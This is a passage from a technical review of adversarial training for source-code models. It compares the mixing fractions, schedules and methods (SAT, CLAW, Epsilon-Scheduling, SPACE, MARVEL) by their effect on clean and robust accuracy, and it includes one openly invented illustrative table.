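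Liu and colleagues lost much less accuracy when they perturbed every instruction, probably because most randomly perturbed prompts still resemble ordinary ones. Searched attacks select for unusual programs, so a model trained only on those is less suited to the code it will normally receive. Making all the training data adversarial may therefore be tolerable for typos and synonyms but is risky for searched attacks.

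### Choosing a fraction with a sweep

A team can test different fractions of adversarial data using one pool of adversarial programs. To build the pool, it trains a standard model and attacks it once on every training program. It then trains new models with, say, 0, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the original programs replaced by their altered versions from the pool. The team keeps the number of examples and weight updates constant, and trains several models at each fraction with different random draws and seeds. Once it has found a reasonable fraction, it can separately test replacing the pool during training, which is a question of timing.

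The team should then run new attacks against each finished model, using validation programs held out from training. The following results are invented to show what the sweep might produce.

| Adversarial fraction | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| 10% | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| 25% | 79.5 | 57.0 |
| 50% | 79.0 | 60.0 |
| 75% | 78.0 | 61.0 |
| 100% | 75.0 | 61.0 |

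The team can rule out 100% immediately, because 75% gives the same robust accuracy and a higher clean accuracy. It can also rule out 0%, since 10% adds robustness at no cost. The choice among the others depends on *q*, the share of inputs that will be attacked when the model is in use. Overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

Raising the adversarial share of the training data from 10% to 25% lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 7 points, so it improves overall accuracy when *q*, the share of inputs that are attacked, is above 0.5/7.5, or about 7%. Going from 25% to 50% helps when *q* is above 14%, and going from 50% to 75% helps only when *q* is above 50%. The best training fraction is therefore 10% if 5% of inputs are attacked, and 50% if 20% are attacked. There is no reason for the training fraction to match *q*.

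Most teams will know *q* only roughly. For noisy prompts, they can estimate it by counting how many requests in a real sample contain typos or unusual wording, and the same sample shows which perturbations to train on. Past rates are a less reliable guide for deliberate attacks, because attackers may try more often once they find a method that works. If a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, the team should multiply the second term by the relative harm. In the example, if 5% of inputs are attacked and each successful attack does five times the harm of an ordinary mistake, the best fraction rises from 10% to 50%.

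The half-point differences in the example would be hard to detect in practice, even with five training runs at each fraction. When several fractions give results this close, a team that uses searched attacks can sensibly choose the lowest, because it will need fewer adversarial programs each time it retrains. The team can then test the effect of the number of adversarial programs separately, by generating more of them at the chosen fraction and training a standard model for just as long.

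The best score in a sweep also tends to be too high, because which fraction wins depends partly on chance. If six fractions were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest score would on average be about 1.3 points above the true value. The team should therefore retest the chosen model on a test set not used to choose it, with a fresh attack on that model. It should retest the standard model in the same way, on the same programs.

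## When to introduce adversarial data during training

Two models can train on the same number of adversarial programs, with one getting some in every batch from the start and the other learning the task on clean code first. Jia and colleagues argue that a good schedule lets a model become more robust without losing clean accuracy. Their method, staggered adversarial training (SAT), raised one Python summarisation model's clean F1 by about 5 points and its robust F1 by about 11. But SAT also changes the proportion of adversarial programs and the number of weight updates, so the gains may not come from timing.

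### How staggered adversarial training works

SAT is a way to fine-tune a pre-trained code model. During pre-training, an encoder, the part of the network that converts code into vectors, learns from unlabelled programs. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a task with labelled examples. Jia and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning only for robustness would overwrite what the encoder had learned, so they alternated between ordinary and adversarial training. Each epoch has up to two stages:

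1. The model trains on every clean batch.
2. If the epoch's number is a multiple of the attack interval τ, SAT goes through all the batches again. For each one, it attacks the current model and trains it on the resulting adversarial programs before moving to the next batch.

Jia and colleagues compared this with attacking the model at every batch, a method they took from image recognition. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard image algorithm, in which every weight update uses only adversarial examples. If Jia and colleagues followed it exactly, they fine-tuned their every-batch models without any clean programs.

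In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method, the model keeps training on the same adversarial programs between attacks, so a longer interval τ means it trains on older ones. SAT trains on each adversarial program immediately after generating it, so lengthening the interval makes adversarial training less frequent.

Jia and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10 epochs. The table shows how many passes over the data SAT makes in that time.

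| τ | Clean passes | Adversarial passes | Adversarial share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9% |

The adversarial share is 1/(τ + 1). Raising τ from 1 to 10 reduces that share from 50% to 9% and the number of passes from 20 to 11, so comparing different values of τ can't show whether timing matters.

At τ = 10, the position of the single adversarial pass depends on whether the software numbers epochs from 0 or 1. Counting from 1 puts the pass last, as in the adversarial fine-tuning that worked badly for code2vec. If the count starts at 0, the pass comes right after the first clean epoch, and the nine clean epochs that follow could weaken its effect.

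### Results on four tasks

The most direct test of SAT used ContraCode, an existing encoder pre-trained to give random variants of a program similar representations. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned it for code summarisation in Python and Java, code completion in Python (predicting the next six tokens) and clone detection in Java. Each table cell gives the clean F1, followed by the F1 under an attack that changes one place in the program.

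| Task | Standard training | Attack at every batch | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Python | 36.28 / 28.97 | 35.88 / 31.29 | 41.01 / 39.80 |
| Summarisation, Java | 41.37 / 33.01 | 38.67 / 35.91 | 41.27 / 38.14 |
| Completion, Python | 57.70 / 54.83 | 57.21 / 56.80 | 58.04 / 57.01 |
| Clone detection, Java | 69.25 / 68.86 | 69.20 / 68.88 | 69.47 / 69.08 |

SAT beat every-batch training on clean and robust F1 in all four tasks, and its clean F1 was never more than 0.1 points below that of standard training. However, clean F1 rose substantially only in Python summarisation. In Java summarisation, SAT raised robust F1 by 5.1 points but did not raise clean F1. In completion, it was barely more robust than every-batch training, and in clone detection all three methods scored about the same.

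The difference between Python and Java summarisation may be due to the amount of training data, which was about 200,000 functions for Python and about 500,000 for Java. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also saw clean F1 rise on reduced datasets, probably because the altered programs added variety. If added variety also explains SAT's clean gain in Python, that gain would shrink with more training data.

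Jia and colleagues also varied τ, from attacks at every batch to one round of attacks every 10 epochs, and found the best balance of clean and robust F1 at τ = 1. At that setting, the adversarial share is 50%, the same share that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used without staggering, so τ = 1 may have worked best because of the share of adversarial programs rather than the schedule.

SAT improved a transformer, the architecture behind today's large code models, much less than an LSTM. The models in the table above use LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads code one token at a time. Jia and colleagues tested SAT on both architectures for Python summarisation, starting from encoders they had pre-trained with adversarial views. Compared with standard fine-tuning of the same encoder, SAT raised the LSTM's clean F1 by 5.6 points (from 36.57 to 42.12) and its robust F1 by 10.7 points (from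 29.97 to 40.70). It raised the transformer's clean F1 by 1.0 point (from 35.37 to 36.39) and its robust F1 by 3.2 points (from 32.31 to 35.53).

### Is the schedule responsible?

A survey of language models for code, *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024), credits SAT with improving both accuracy and robustness. The results support this claim for the models Jia and colleagues tested, but they are much weaker evidence that the schedule caused the improvement.

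At τ = 1, SAT and every-batch training both attack every training program once per epoch, so they carry out the same number of attacks over 10 epochs. As the algorithms are written, the main difference is that SAT adds 10 clean passes, which lowers the adversarial share from 100% to 50% and doubles the number of weight updates. A model trained for 20 passes on half-clean, half-adversarial batches would match SAT on both measures without any staggering, and it might do just as well.

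The extra updates may not matter much, because Jia and colleagues report that 10 epochs were enough for the models to converge in practice. They also used validation data to choose the best version of each model. The share of adversarial data is a more likely explanation. Jia and colleagues conclude that code models seem to benefit from "milder adversarial training during fine-tuning", which describes a lower share at least as well as a different schedule.

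Every-batch training is also a harsher baseline than the earlier method for code. Ramakrishnan and colleagues included clean programs in the loss and generated attacks by epoch, not by batch. Jia and colleagues cite that work as the source of their baseline but describe attacks at every batch. To show that SAT improves on earlier methods for code, they would have needed to compare it with the original mixture of clean and adversarial loss.

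They attribute SAT's success to preserving more of the pre-training. As evidence, they measured how far fine-tuning moved the encoder's weights from their pre-trained values. The distance for ContraCode was 218 with standard training, 243 with SAT and 345 with every-batch training. SAT moved the weights much less than every-batch training, even though it made twice as many updates. However, mixing clean programs into every batch might also keep the weights close to where they started.

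Comparison with the baseline without pre-training gives mixed support to the idea that every-batch training erases what the encoder has learned. If it does, a pre-trained model should do no better after every-batch training than a model that was never pre-trained. In Java summarisation, ContraCode's advantage in clean F1 over the baseline did shrink, from 2.95 points under standard training to 0.86 under every-batch training. But its advantage grew from 0.98 to 1.81 points in completion, and from 2.05 to 3.08 in clone detection.

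For Python summarisation, when to introduce adversarial data depends on which of two conflicting results is right. Jia and colleagues report ContraCode's F1 after every-batch training as 35.88 clean and 31.29 robust in one comparison, and as 32.80 and 32.39 in another. The clean scores differ by about 3 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the standard deviation between training runs was only about 0.2. If the higher clean score is right, every-batch training lowers clean F1 by 0.4 points and keeps almost all of the benefit of pre-training, but if the lower score is right, it lowers clean F1 by 3.5 points and removes that benefit. SAT beats every-batch training either way, but only the lower score shows the large loss of clean accuracy that SAT is supposed to prevent.

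### An experiment that would isolate timing

A team could find out when to introduce adversarial data by giving several models the same amount of training and changing only the order of clean and adversarial data. In the design below, every model makes 20 passes over the same programs, and each adversarial program comes from an attack on the model's current weights.

| Run | Clean passes | Adversarial passes | Order |
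|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 | 0 | Clean only |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | Half of each batch is adversarial |
| Staggered | 10 | 10 | A clean pass, then an adversarial pass, and so on |
| Late | 10 | 10 | All clean passes first |
| Adversarial only | 0 | 20 | An attack at every batch |

The mixed, staggered and late runs have the same adversarial share and require the same number of attacks, so any difference between them comes from timing. Comparing the mixed run with the standard and adversarial-only runs would show the effect of the share. The learning rate should stay constant. If it falls during training, as it did in Jia and colleagues' experiments, adversarial programs introduced late change the weights less than those introduced early.

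If timing explains SAT's advantage of more than 5 points of clean F1 in Python summarisation, the staggered run should beat the mixed run by a similar amount. Jia and colleagues measured little variation between runs, so five runs of each kind would easily detect a difference that large. The team should also repeat the experiment on a model without pre-training. If SAT works by protecting what the encoder learned in pre-training, its advantage should be smaller there.

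### Raising the strength of attacks gradually

SAT switches between clean programs and full-strength attacks. A schedule can also start with weak attacks and strengthen them as the model learns. Most of the evidence for this comes from image recognition, where developers can adjust the strength of an attack in very small steps.

Cai and colleagues measured attack strength by the number of steps in projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly alters an image to raise the model's loss. More steps usually produce a more damaging image within the same limit on pixel changes. Their curriculum starts with clean images (zero steps) and adds a step whenever the model's accuracy on validation images has not improved for 10 epochs.

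On its own, this curriculum did worse than ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 network trained with the curriculum classified 41.1% of images correctly under the most damaging attack tested, compared with 45.4% when it trained against strong attacks from the start. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the figures were 0% with the curriculum and 19.6% with ordinary adversarial training. One reason was forgetting, since the SVHN model withstood six-step attacks almost perfectly after training against seven-step attacks, but its accuracy against them fell below 10% two lessons later.

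Cai and colleagues therefore mixed clean images in each batch with images from every attack strength used so far, and had the model round each pixel to one of 16 values before classifying an image. With both changes, accuracy under attack rose to 65.9% on CIFAR-10 and 75.7% on SVHN. The curriculum helped once rounding was in place, since ResNet-50 without batch mixing reached 62.8% on CIFAR-10 with the curriculum and rounding, but 46.3% with rounding alone. Rounding can also make gradients less useful to an attacker, so these scores may overstate the model's robustness. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.5%, compared with 94.3% after standard training.

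In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) raised ε, the limit on pixel changes, instead of the number of steps. They found that a high limit slows early training because the gradients are small near the network's random starting weights. For linear classifiers, they proved that when ε is large enough, a model that gives the same answer for every input minimises the adversarial loss.

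Their remedy, warm-up, is to start with ε at or near zero and raise it to the target. The effect depended on the network. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, a linear warm-up reduced clean error from 28.3% to 23.6%, while error under attack stayed at about 56%. For ResNet-18, clean error hardly changed, and error under attack fell from 55.0% to 53.5%.

The full method, periodic adversarial scheduling, also resets ε and the learning rate twice during training. It saves a model at the end of each of the three periods and combines the three models' predictions. ResNet-18's error under attack then fell to 48.6%, but three models trained with a constant ε reached 49.0% when combined in the same way, so nearly all of this further gain came from combining models. The combination also triples the computation for each prediction, and its clean error was 20.3%, compared with 18.6% for the single model.

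### Gradual attacks during fine-tuning

The closest parallel to SAT in image recognition is Epsilon-Scheduling. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* for models pre-trained without attacks. They found that full-strength attacks from the first epoch delayed learning of the new task. On photographs of aircraft, with ε at 4/255, validation accuracy passed 5% only after epoch 30 of 50. On Caltech256, an easier dataset of varied objects, it passed 5% at around epoch 10.

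Epsilon-Scheduling multiplies the target ε by a factor α that depends on the epoch *t*:

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set *T*₁ to 12 and *T*₂ to 37. The model trains on clean images for about the first quarter of the 50 epochs, on gradually stronger attacks for the next half, and on full-strength attacks after that. At epoch 22, for example, α is 10/25, so a target of 4/255 gives an ε of 1.6/255.

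Tests of the schedule covered six pre-trained models on each of five datasets. With the target at 4/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations, from an average of 38.2% to 76.2%. Robust accuracy rose in 21 of the 30, and the average went from 20.6% to 36.0%. With the target at 8/255, clean accuracy again rose in every combination, and robust accuracy rose in 28.

Those comparisons have the same weakness as the SAT results, because the schedule both delays and reduces adversarial training. Over the 50 epochs, ε averages only half its target. But Ngnawé and colleagues also trained some models with ε drawn at random each epoch between zero and the target, which gives the same average strength without the gradual rise. The table shows the results for Swin, a vision transformer, with a target of 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

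| Dataset | Full strength throughout | Random strength each epoch | Epsilon-Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 | 30.1 / 7.9 | 73.8 / 32.0 |
| Cars | 60.2 / 29.7 | 70.9 / 35.3 | 84.7 / 43.2 |
| Caltech256 | 80.0 / 57.2 | 83.5 / 55.5 | 85.4 / 56.4 |

On aircraft and cars, gradually raising the attack strength did much better than using random strengths with the same average, so the order of the attacks mattered. On Caltech256, the easiest of the three, the order made little difference. This is much better evidence that timing matters than the SAT results, though it comes from a different kind of data.

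Attack strength also has to rise gradually. When Swin was trained on clean photographs of cars for 12 epochs and then switched abruptly to full-strength attacks, its clean accuracy ended at 1.9%. An abrupt switch after 5 epochs left it at 64.2%. SAT also switches abruptly but doesn't cause such a collapse, possibly because the adversarial passes start early and training keeps returning to clean programs.

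Developers who use a schedule still have to choose between clean and robust accuracy. On cars, Swin reached 81.1% clean and 48.6% robust accuracy when the rise started after 5 epochs and reached full strength at epoch 25, compared with 84.7% and 43.2% under the default schedule. By the break-even formula, the earlier rise is better when attackers alter more than 40% of inputs. The trade-off was sharper for models that were already robust from pre-training. One of these, a ConvNeXt, gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy on aircraft from the schedule but lost 12.3 points of robust accuracy.

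Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the same delay in learning occurs in language models. The code results give some reason to expect a smaller effect. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, attacking at every batch lowered clean F1 by at most 3.6 points compared with standard training of the same model. Swin's clean accuracy on aircraft, by contrast, ended at 7.7%, so a gradual schedule had much more lost accuracy to recover.

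### What a gradual schedule could mean for code

Code has no equivalent of ε that a developer can raise by a tiny amount. As Yefet and colleagues point out, renaming even one variable changes the program everywhere that variable occurs. The obvious substitutes for ε are the number of places an attack may change and the number of transformations it may apply.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding*, found some support for using the number of transformations as a measure of difficulty. They applied several semantics-preserving transformations to programs in sequence, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Even after training on the original programs and all the altered versions, CodeBERT performed steadily worse as the number of transformations rose.

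How an attacker chooses edits can matter more than how many they make. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that one transformation with words chosen by gradient often did more damage than five with random words, so a schedule that moved from one gradient-chosen edit to five random ones could make the attack weaker. A better schedule might start with random words in one place, then use the gradient to choose the words, then search for the most damaging place, and only then allow more edits.

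Training on attacks that change more places in the code may not improve robustness much. Jia and colleagues trained their full method on attacks that changed one place, then tested it on attacks that changed up to five. Robust F1 in Python summarisation fell only from 40.70 to 38.10. If training on attacks that changed up to five places recovered all of that loss, it would add 2.6 points.

Two groups have tried gradual schedules on code, but neither searched for damaging edits. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on original programs first and on more heavily transformed ones later. For algorithm classification, though, they concluded that ordering the data by class difficulty worked better, so their gain of about 10% over the previous best result on that task is not evidence for gradually stronger transformations. They also averaged predictions over altered copies of each test program,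 which may account for part of their gains.

Kadosh, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Advising OpenMP Parallelization via a Graph-Based Approach with Transformers*, used a schedule much closer to Epsilon-Scheduling. Their models predict whether a loop in C or C++ should run in parallel using the OpenMP programming interface. They trained on the original code in the first epoch, renamed 10%, 20% and 30% of each program's variables in the next three, and renamed 40% in every later epoch.

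Clean accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.8% for PragFormer, an earlier model for this task, and from 87.0% to 87.2% for GraphCodeBERT. With about 5,500 test programs, the standard error of each score is about half a point, so these gains may be due to chance. Kadosh and colleagues give no robust accuracy for the models trained this way and did not try renaming 40% of variables from the start. The result is mildly encouraging about clean accuracy, but it does not show whether a gradual increase helps.

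No one appears to have tested a gradual schedule with search-based attacks on code. A team could train one model on clean programs for the first quarter of the epochs, then gradually strengthen the attacks from random words to a full search, and give a second model the same attacks in random order. If the two models have the same clean and robust accuracy, the team can use the simpler method of mixing clean and adversarial programs from the first epoch.

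## Adversarial views and other methods meant to preserve clean accuracy

Staggered adversarial training (SAT) is meant to protect clean accuracy by limiting the attacks during fine-tuning. Another approach is to make the encoder more robust during pre-training. Jia and colleagues did this with CLAW (contrastive learning with adversarial views), which they combined with SAT to form CLAWSAT. In Python summarisation, CLAWSAT scored 5.8 points higher on clean F1 and 11.7 points higher on robust F1 than an existing encoder with standard fine-tuning. CLAW contributed only about 1 point to each gain.

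### Contrastive pre-training

In contrastive pre-training, an encoder learns to give similar representations to different versions of the same program. This needs no labels, because a program and its transformed copy form a matching pair. Training moves the pair's representations closer together and away from those of other programs in the batch. If it only moved pairs together, the encoder could meet the objective by giving every program the same representation.

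*Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020) presents ContraCode, which uses a compiler to produce random variants of JavaScript code. The method is meant to train an encoder to learn what code does, whereas models such as BERT learn by filling in missing words. Jia and colleagues adapted ContraCode to Python and Java and used it as their baseline.

For two versions of a program with representations *z*₁ and *z*₂, the loss is

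$$\ell(P_1,P_2)=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/t)}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/t)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. *N(i)* contains everything in the batch except version *i*. The temperature *t* sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

Suppose *t* is 0.1 and the batch contains two other programs, each with a similarity of 0.1 to both versions. If the two versions have a similarity of 0.9, the fraction is 99.9% and the loss is about 0.0007, so the encoder learns almost nothing from the pair. If their similarity is 0.3, the fraction is 79% and the loss is 0.24, more than 300 times higher. Random changes often produce easy pairs like the first, which is the reason to search for harder ones.

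### How CLAW chooses the third version

CLAW uses three versions of each program: the original *P*, a randomly altered version *P*<sub>rand</sub>, and an adversarial version *P*<sub>adv</sub>, chosen to lie as far as possible from the original in representation space. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(P,P_{\text{rand}})+\ell(P_{\text{rand}},P_{\text{adv}})\big]\quad\text{where}\quad P_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{P'}\ell(P,P')$$

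For each batch, CLAW first holds the encoder's weights θ fixed, picks one place at random in each program, and uses the gradient to look for the word that moves the representation furthest from the original's. It then holds the altered programs fixed and updates the weights to bring the versions' representations closer together. The loss never compares the adversarial version with the original directly, but training links them by pulling the random version towards both.

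The attacks in earlier sections raise the error on a task. CLAW has no task yet, so it can only search for changes that move the representation. Some of these may not matter for method naming or clone detection, and the search may miss changes that do.

CLAW also differs from ContraCode by adding both a search and a third version of every program. Jia and colleagues did not test a third version with random changes, so even CLAW's small gains may not come from the search.

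### What the adversarial views add

CLAW's clearest result comes from freezing the encoder after pre-training and training only the part of the model that produces the summary. In Python, robust F1 rose 3.58 points, from 15.47 with ContraCode to 19.05 with CLAW, although the paper's text gives the increase as 4.38. Clean F1 stayed at about 25.5. In Java, robust F1 rose by only 0.51 points and clean F1 by 1.58.

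Few developers would use a frozen encoder for this task, because fine-tuning the whole model works much better. ContraCode reached a robust F1 of 28.97 in Python after standard fine-tuning. The table shows how much CLAW added to ContraCode when both encoders were fully fine-tuned in the same way. Each cell gives the change in clean F1, then in robust F1.

| Fine-tuning | Summarisation, Python | Summarisation, Java | Completion, Python | Clone detection, Java |
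|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.29 / +1.00 | −0.14 / +0.52 | −0.05 / −0.08 | +0.38 / +0.09 |
| Attack at every batch | +0.17 / +0.26 | +0.19 / +0.19 | +0.23 / +0.32 | +0.20 / +0.12 |
| SAT | +1.11 / +0.90 | +0.50 / +0.66 | +0.76 / +0.20 | +0.26 / +0.17 |

Two of these cells are uncertain. For CLAW with standard fine-tuning in Java summarisation, Jia and colleagues report a robust F1 of 33.53 in one table and 32.53 in another. With the lower figure, the gain of 0.52 would become a loss of 0.48. The every-batch result for Python summarisation uses the lower of the two conflicting clean scores for ContraCode.

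When both encoders are fine-tuned with SAT, the views account for 19% of CLAWSAT's clean gain in Python summarisation (1.11 of 5.84 points) and 8% of its robust gain (0.90 of 11.73). In Java summarisation, they account for 11% of the robust gain and all of the clean gain, since SAT alone lowered clean F1 by 0.10 and the views raised it by 0.50. The views seem to help clean accuracy a little, but nearly all the robustness in summarisation comes from fine-tuning.

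The differences in summarisation are larger than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points over five trials. But Jia and colleagues don't say whether each trial repeated the pre-training. If they pre-trained each encoder only once, some of the difference could come from random variation in pre-training.

The choice of transformations also mattered more in fine-tuning than in pre-training. Robust F1 in Python summarisation was about 35 when SAT's attacks could only insert code and about 40 when they could only replace names and values. Varying the pre-training transformations while keeping fine-tuning the same changed robust F1 by at most 0.7 points.

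On a transformer, adversarial views made the model slightly less robust. After standard fine-tuning, CLAW scored 35.37 clean and 32.31 robust, while ContraCode scored 34.93 and 32.86. CLAW's maximum learning rate in pre-training was a tenth of ContraCode's, which may have contributed to the difference. Jia and colleagues did not combine ContraCode with SAT on the transformer, so CLAWSAT's scores there don't show what the views added.

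### How fine-tuning can erase pre-training

CLAW's advantage in Python robust F1 shrank from 3.58 points with a frozen encoder to 1.00 after standard fine-tuning. The standard fine-tuning loss doesn't keep the representations of a program's versions close together, so the encoder can come to depend on names again. Attacking at every batch trains for robustness, but it trains both encoders in the same way, and CLAW's advantage nearly disappeared.

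Jia and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved for CLAW, as they did for ContraCode (described in the previous section). Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights.

| Fine-tuning | ContraCode | CLAW |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 218.1 | 208.0 |
| SAT | 242.7 | 232.6 |
| Attack at every batch | 345.4 | 323.4 |

The distance the weights moved depended much more on the fine-tuning method than on the choice of encoder, since starting from CLAW reduced it by only 4% to 6%. Standard fine-tuning moved CLAW's weights the least of the three methods but left it with the lowest robust F1, so even a small movement can erase robustness if it changes the wrong weights.

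A more direct test would check whether a fine-tuned encoder still gives an altered program nearly the same representation as the original. Jia and colleagues ran a similar test before fine-tuning. For each of 100 test programs, they found the training program with the closest representation, then attacked the test program and repeated the search. The closest match stayed the same for 68% of programs with CLAW and 57% with ContraCode. Repeating this test on more programs after each kind of fine-tuning would show how much of that difference remains.

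Stronger attacks don't settle the question either. The table shows robust F1 in Python summarisation when the attacker may change one to five places.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraCode, standard fine-tuning | 28.97 | 28.29 | 27.32 | 26.24 | 25.14 |
| CLAWSAT | 40.70 | 40.58 | 39.67 | 38.90 | 38.10 |

CLAWSAT's lead grows from 11.7 to 13.0 points. However, ContraCode had no adversarial fine-tuning, so SAT alone might produce the same pattern.

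### Random views for newer encoders

If searching for adversarial versions of the code during pre-training is impractical, a team can still use random ones. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) continued the pre-training of four encoders, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on Java and Python functions. Its method, InvPT, makes random edits such as renaming every variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

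The usual contrastive loss pushes apart two altered copies of the same function if they come from different pairs in a batch, because it treats them as different programs. InvPT avoids this by giving all copies of a function the same identifier and pulling them together. It also provides some easy examples by pairing each function with itself and hiding different words in each copy. Removing these easy pairs lowered performance on every unaltered benchmark.

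After fine-tuning, InvPT improved scores on transformed programs in every comparison, by a median of 8.1 points for clone detection and 3.6 for code classification. It also kept or improved clean scores. Some of the test programs were in C and C++, which were not used in InvPT's pre-training, so part of the benefit carried over to other languages.

CLAW's one-point gain is much smaller than these, but CLAW had a harder test because its baseline already used random views and its attacker searched for damaging words. He et al. tested InvPT on random combinations of the same edits used in pre-training, and they claim robustness only to that family of edits. Even on this easier test, InvPT recovered less than half of the performance lost to the edits.

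ContraBERT, which applies contrastive learning to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, has shown similar results. *ContraBERT* (2023) reports that it made both models more robust. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025), the ContraBERT models were much less vulnerable to renaming and statement reordering, which also resemble the edits used in ContraBERT's training.

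### SPACE, which perturbs embeddings

The method in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, called SPACE, attacks the model during fine-tuning without choosing new words. It adds small numbers to the embeddings of identifiers, the names of variables, functions and classes. Because embeddings are continuous, SPACE can limit the size of an attack with an ε, as in image recognition:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta),y)\Big]$$

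*E(x)* represents the program's embeddings and δ is the perturbation. SPACE does not perturb keywords such as `if` and `return`, because changing them could change the program's meaning. It also gives every occurrence of a name the same perturbation, so all three occurrences of `count` would shift together in the earlier function that counts words beginning with "a". This behaves like a consistent renaming, although the perturbed embedding usually matches no real name.

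For each batch, SPACE does the following:

1. It sets every perturbation to zero.
2. It runs the model and calculates how the loss depends on both the weights and the perturbations.
3. It stores the gradient for the weights, then moves each perturbation in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it within ε.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made *K* passes, then updates the weights with the average of the stored gradients.

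The first pass uses unaltered code, so clean programs supply one of the *K* gradients in every update. With *K* = 3, one-third of SPACE's training mixture is clean. SPACE uses each pass for both the attack and the training, so it needs no separate search.

The table compares GraphCodeBERT with and without SPACE. The code search scores are mean reciprocal ranks, which equal 100 when the correct code always ranks first.

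| Task | Score | Clean, standard → SPACE | Altered, standard → SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | Accuracy (%) | 64.1 → 66.1 | 15 → 23 |
| Code search, six languages | Mean reciprocal rank | 71.3 → 72.4 | 64.7 → 70.3 |
| Answering questions about Python | F1 | 33.5 → 35.3 | 28.6 → 31.7 |
| Answering questions about Java | F1 | 30.2 → 32.0 | 26.4 → 29.3 |

The 15% and 23% figures follow from the success rate of the renaming attack ALERT, which fell from 76.95% to 65.89%. The other tasks used programs altered by fixed transformations, which are a weaker test. Clean scores rose on every task, but the 2-point gain in vulnerability detection is not far above the variation that Štorek and colleagues measured between training runs on that task.

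Choosing which embeddings to change mattered more than searching for the worst change. Gradient-based perturbations of every word reduced ALERT's success rate to 73.53%, while random perturbations that followed SPACE's rule of changing only identifiers reduced it to 69.54%. Combining the rule with the gradient reduced it to 65.89%. Part of the rule's benefit may come from the choice of attack, since ALERT also changes only identifiers.

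### MARVEL, which trains two models together

*Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces MARVEL, which trains one copy of a model on code with perturbed embeddings and another on clean code. Each copy also learns from the other's predictions.

MARVEL first adds random noise to the embeddings of identifiers, with more noise for names that receive more of the model's attention. It then uses the gradient to make the noise more damaging. The noisy copy *a* and the clean copy *c* have the losses

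$$\mathcal{L}_a=(1-\alpha)L_a+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_c\Vert p_a)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_c=(1-\alpha)L_c+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_a\Vert p_c)$$

*L* is each copy's ordinary error on the labels, and KL measures how far its predicted probabilities *p* are from the other copy's. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, except that it compares the predictions of two models instead of one. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.3. A higher value made the models more robust but less accurate on clean code.

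After training both copies, MARVEL freezes them, joins their representations and trains a new classifier on the result. The finished system runs both copies on every program and still adds random noise to one of them.

Wang and colleagues tested MARVEL on five classification datasets against the renaming-based attacks ALERT, MHM and CODA (which also changes code structure). They compared it with SPACE and with CREAM, a method that tries to remove the misleading influence of names, but did not run CREAM on GraphCodeBERT. The table gives average clean accuracy, then average attack success, in per cent.

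| Training | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.9 / 58.9 | 83.4 / 63.7 | 86.9 / 55.8 |
| CREAM | 87.4 / 44.9 | – | 87.3 / 42.1 |
| SPACE | 85.7 / 60.2 | 84.5 / 65.6 | 85.8 / 62.8 |
| MARVEL | 84.5 / 30.2 | 84.5 / 34.2 | 86.7 / 28.6 |

MARVEL roughly halved the attacks' success with little change in average clean accuracy. CREAM gave less robustness but the best clean accuracy on both models where it was tested. A team that expects few attacks might prefer CREAM.

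In Wang and colleagues' tests, SPACE did not reduce average attack success for any of the three models, which conflicts with its developers' results. Wang and colleagues had to adapt SPACE to new models and datasets, and they acknowledge that mistakes in the adaptation could have affected the comparison. The only combination both groups tested with ALERT was GraphCodeBERT for vulnerability detection, where SPACE cut the attack success rate by 4.6 points in Wang and colleagues' test and by 11.1 points in its developers' test. An independent test of SPACE would be more informative than either result.

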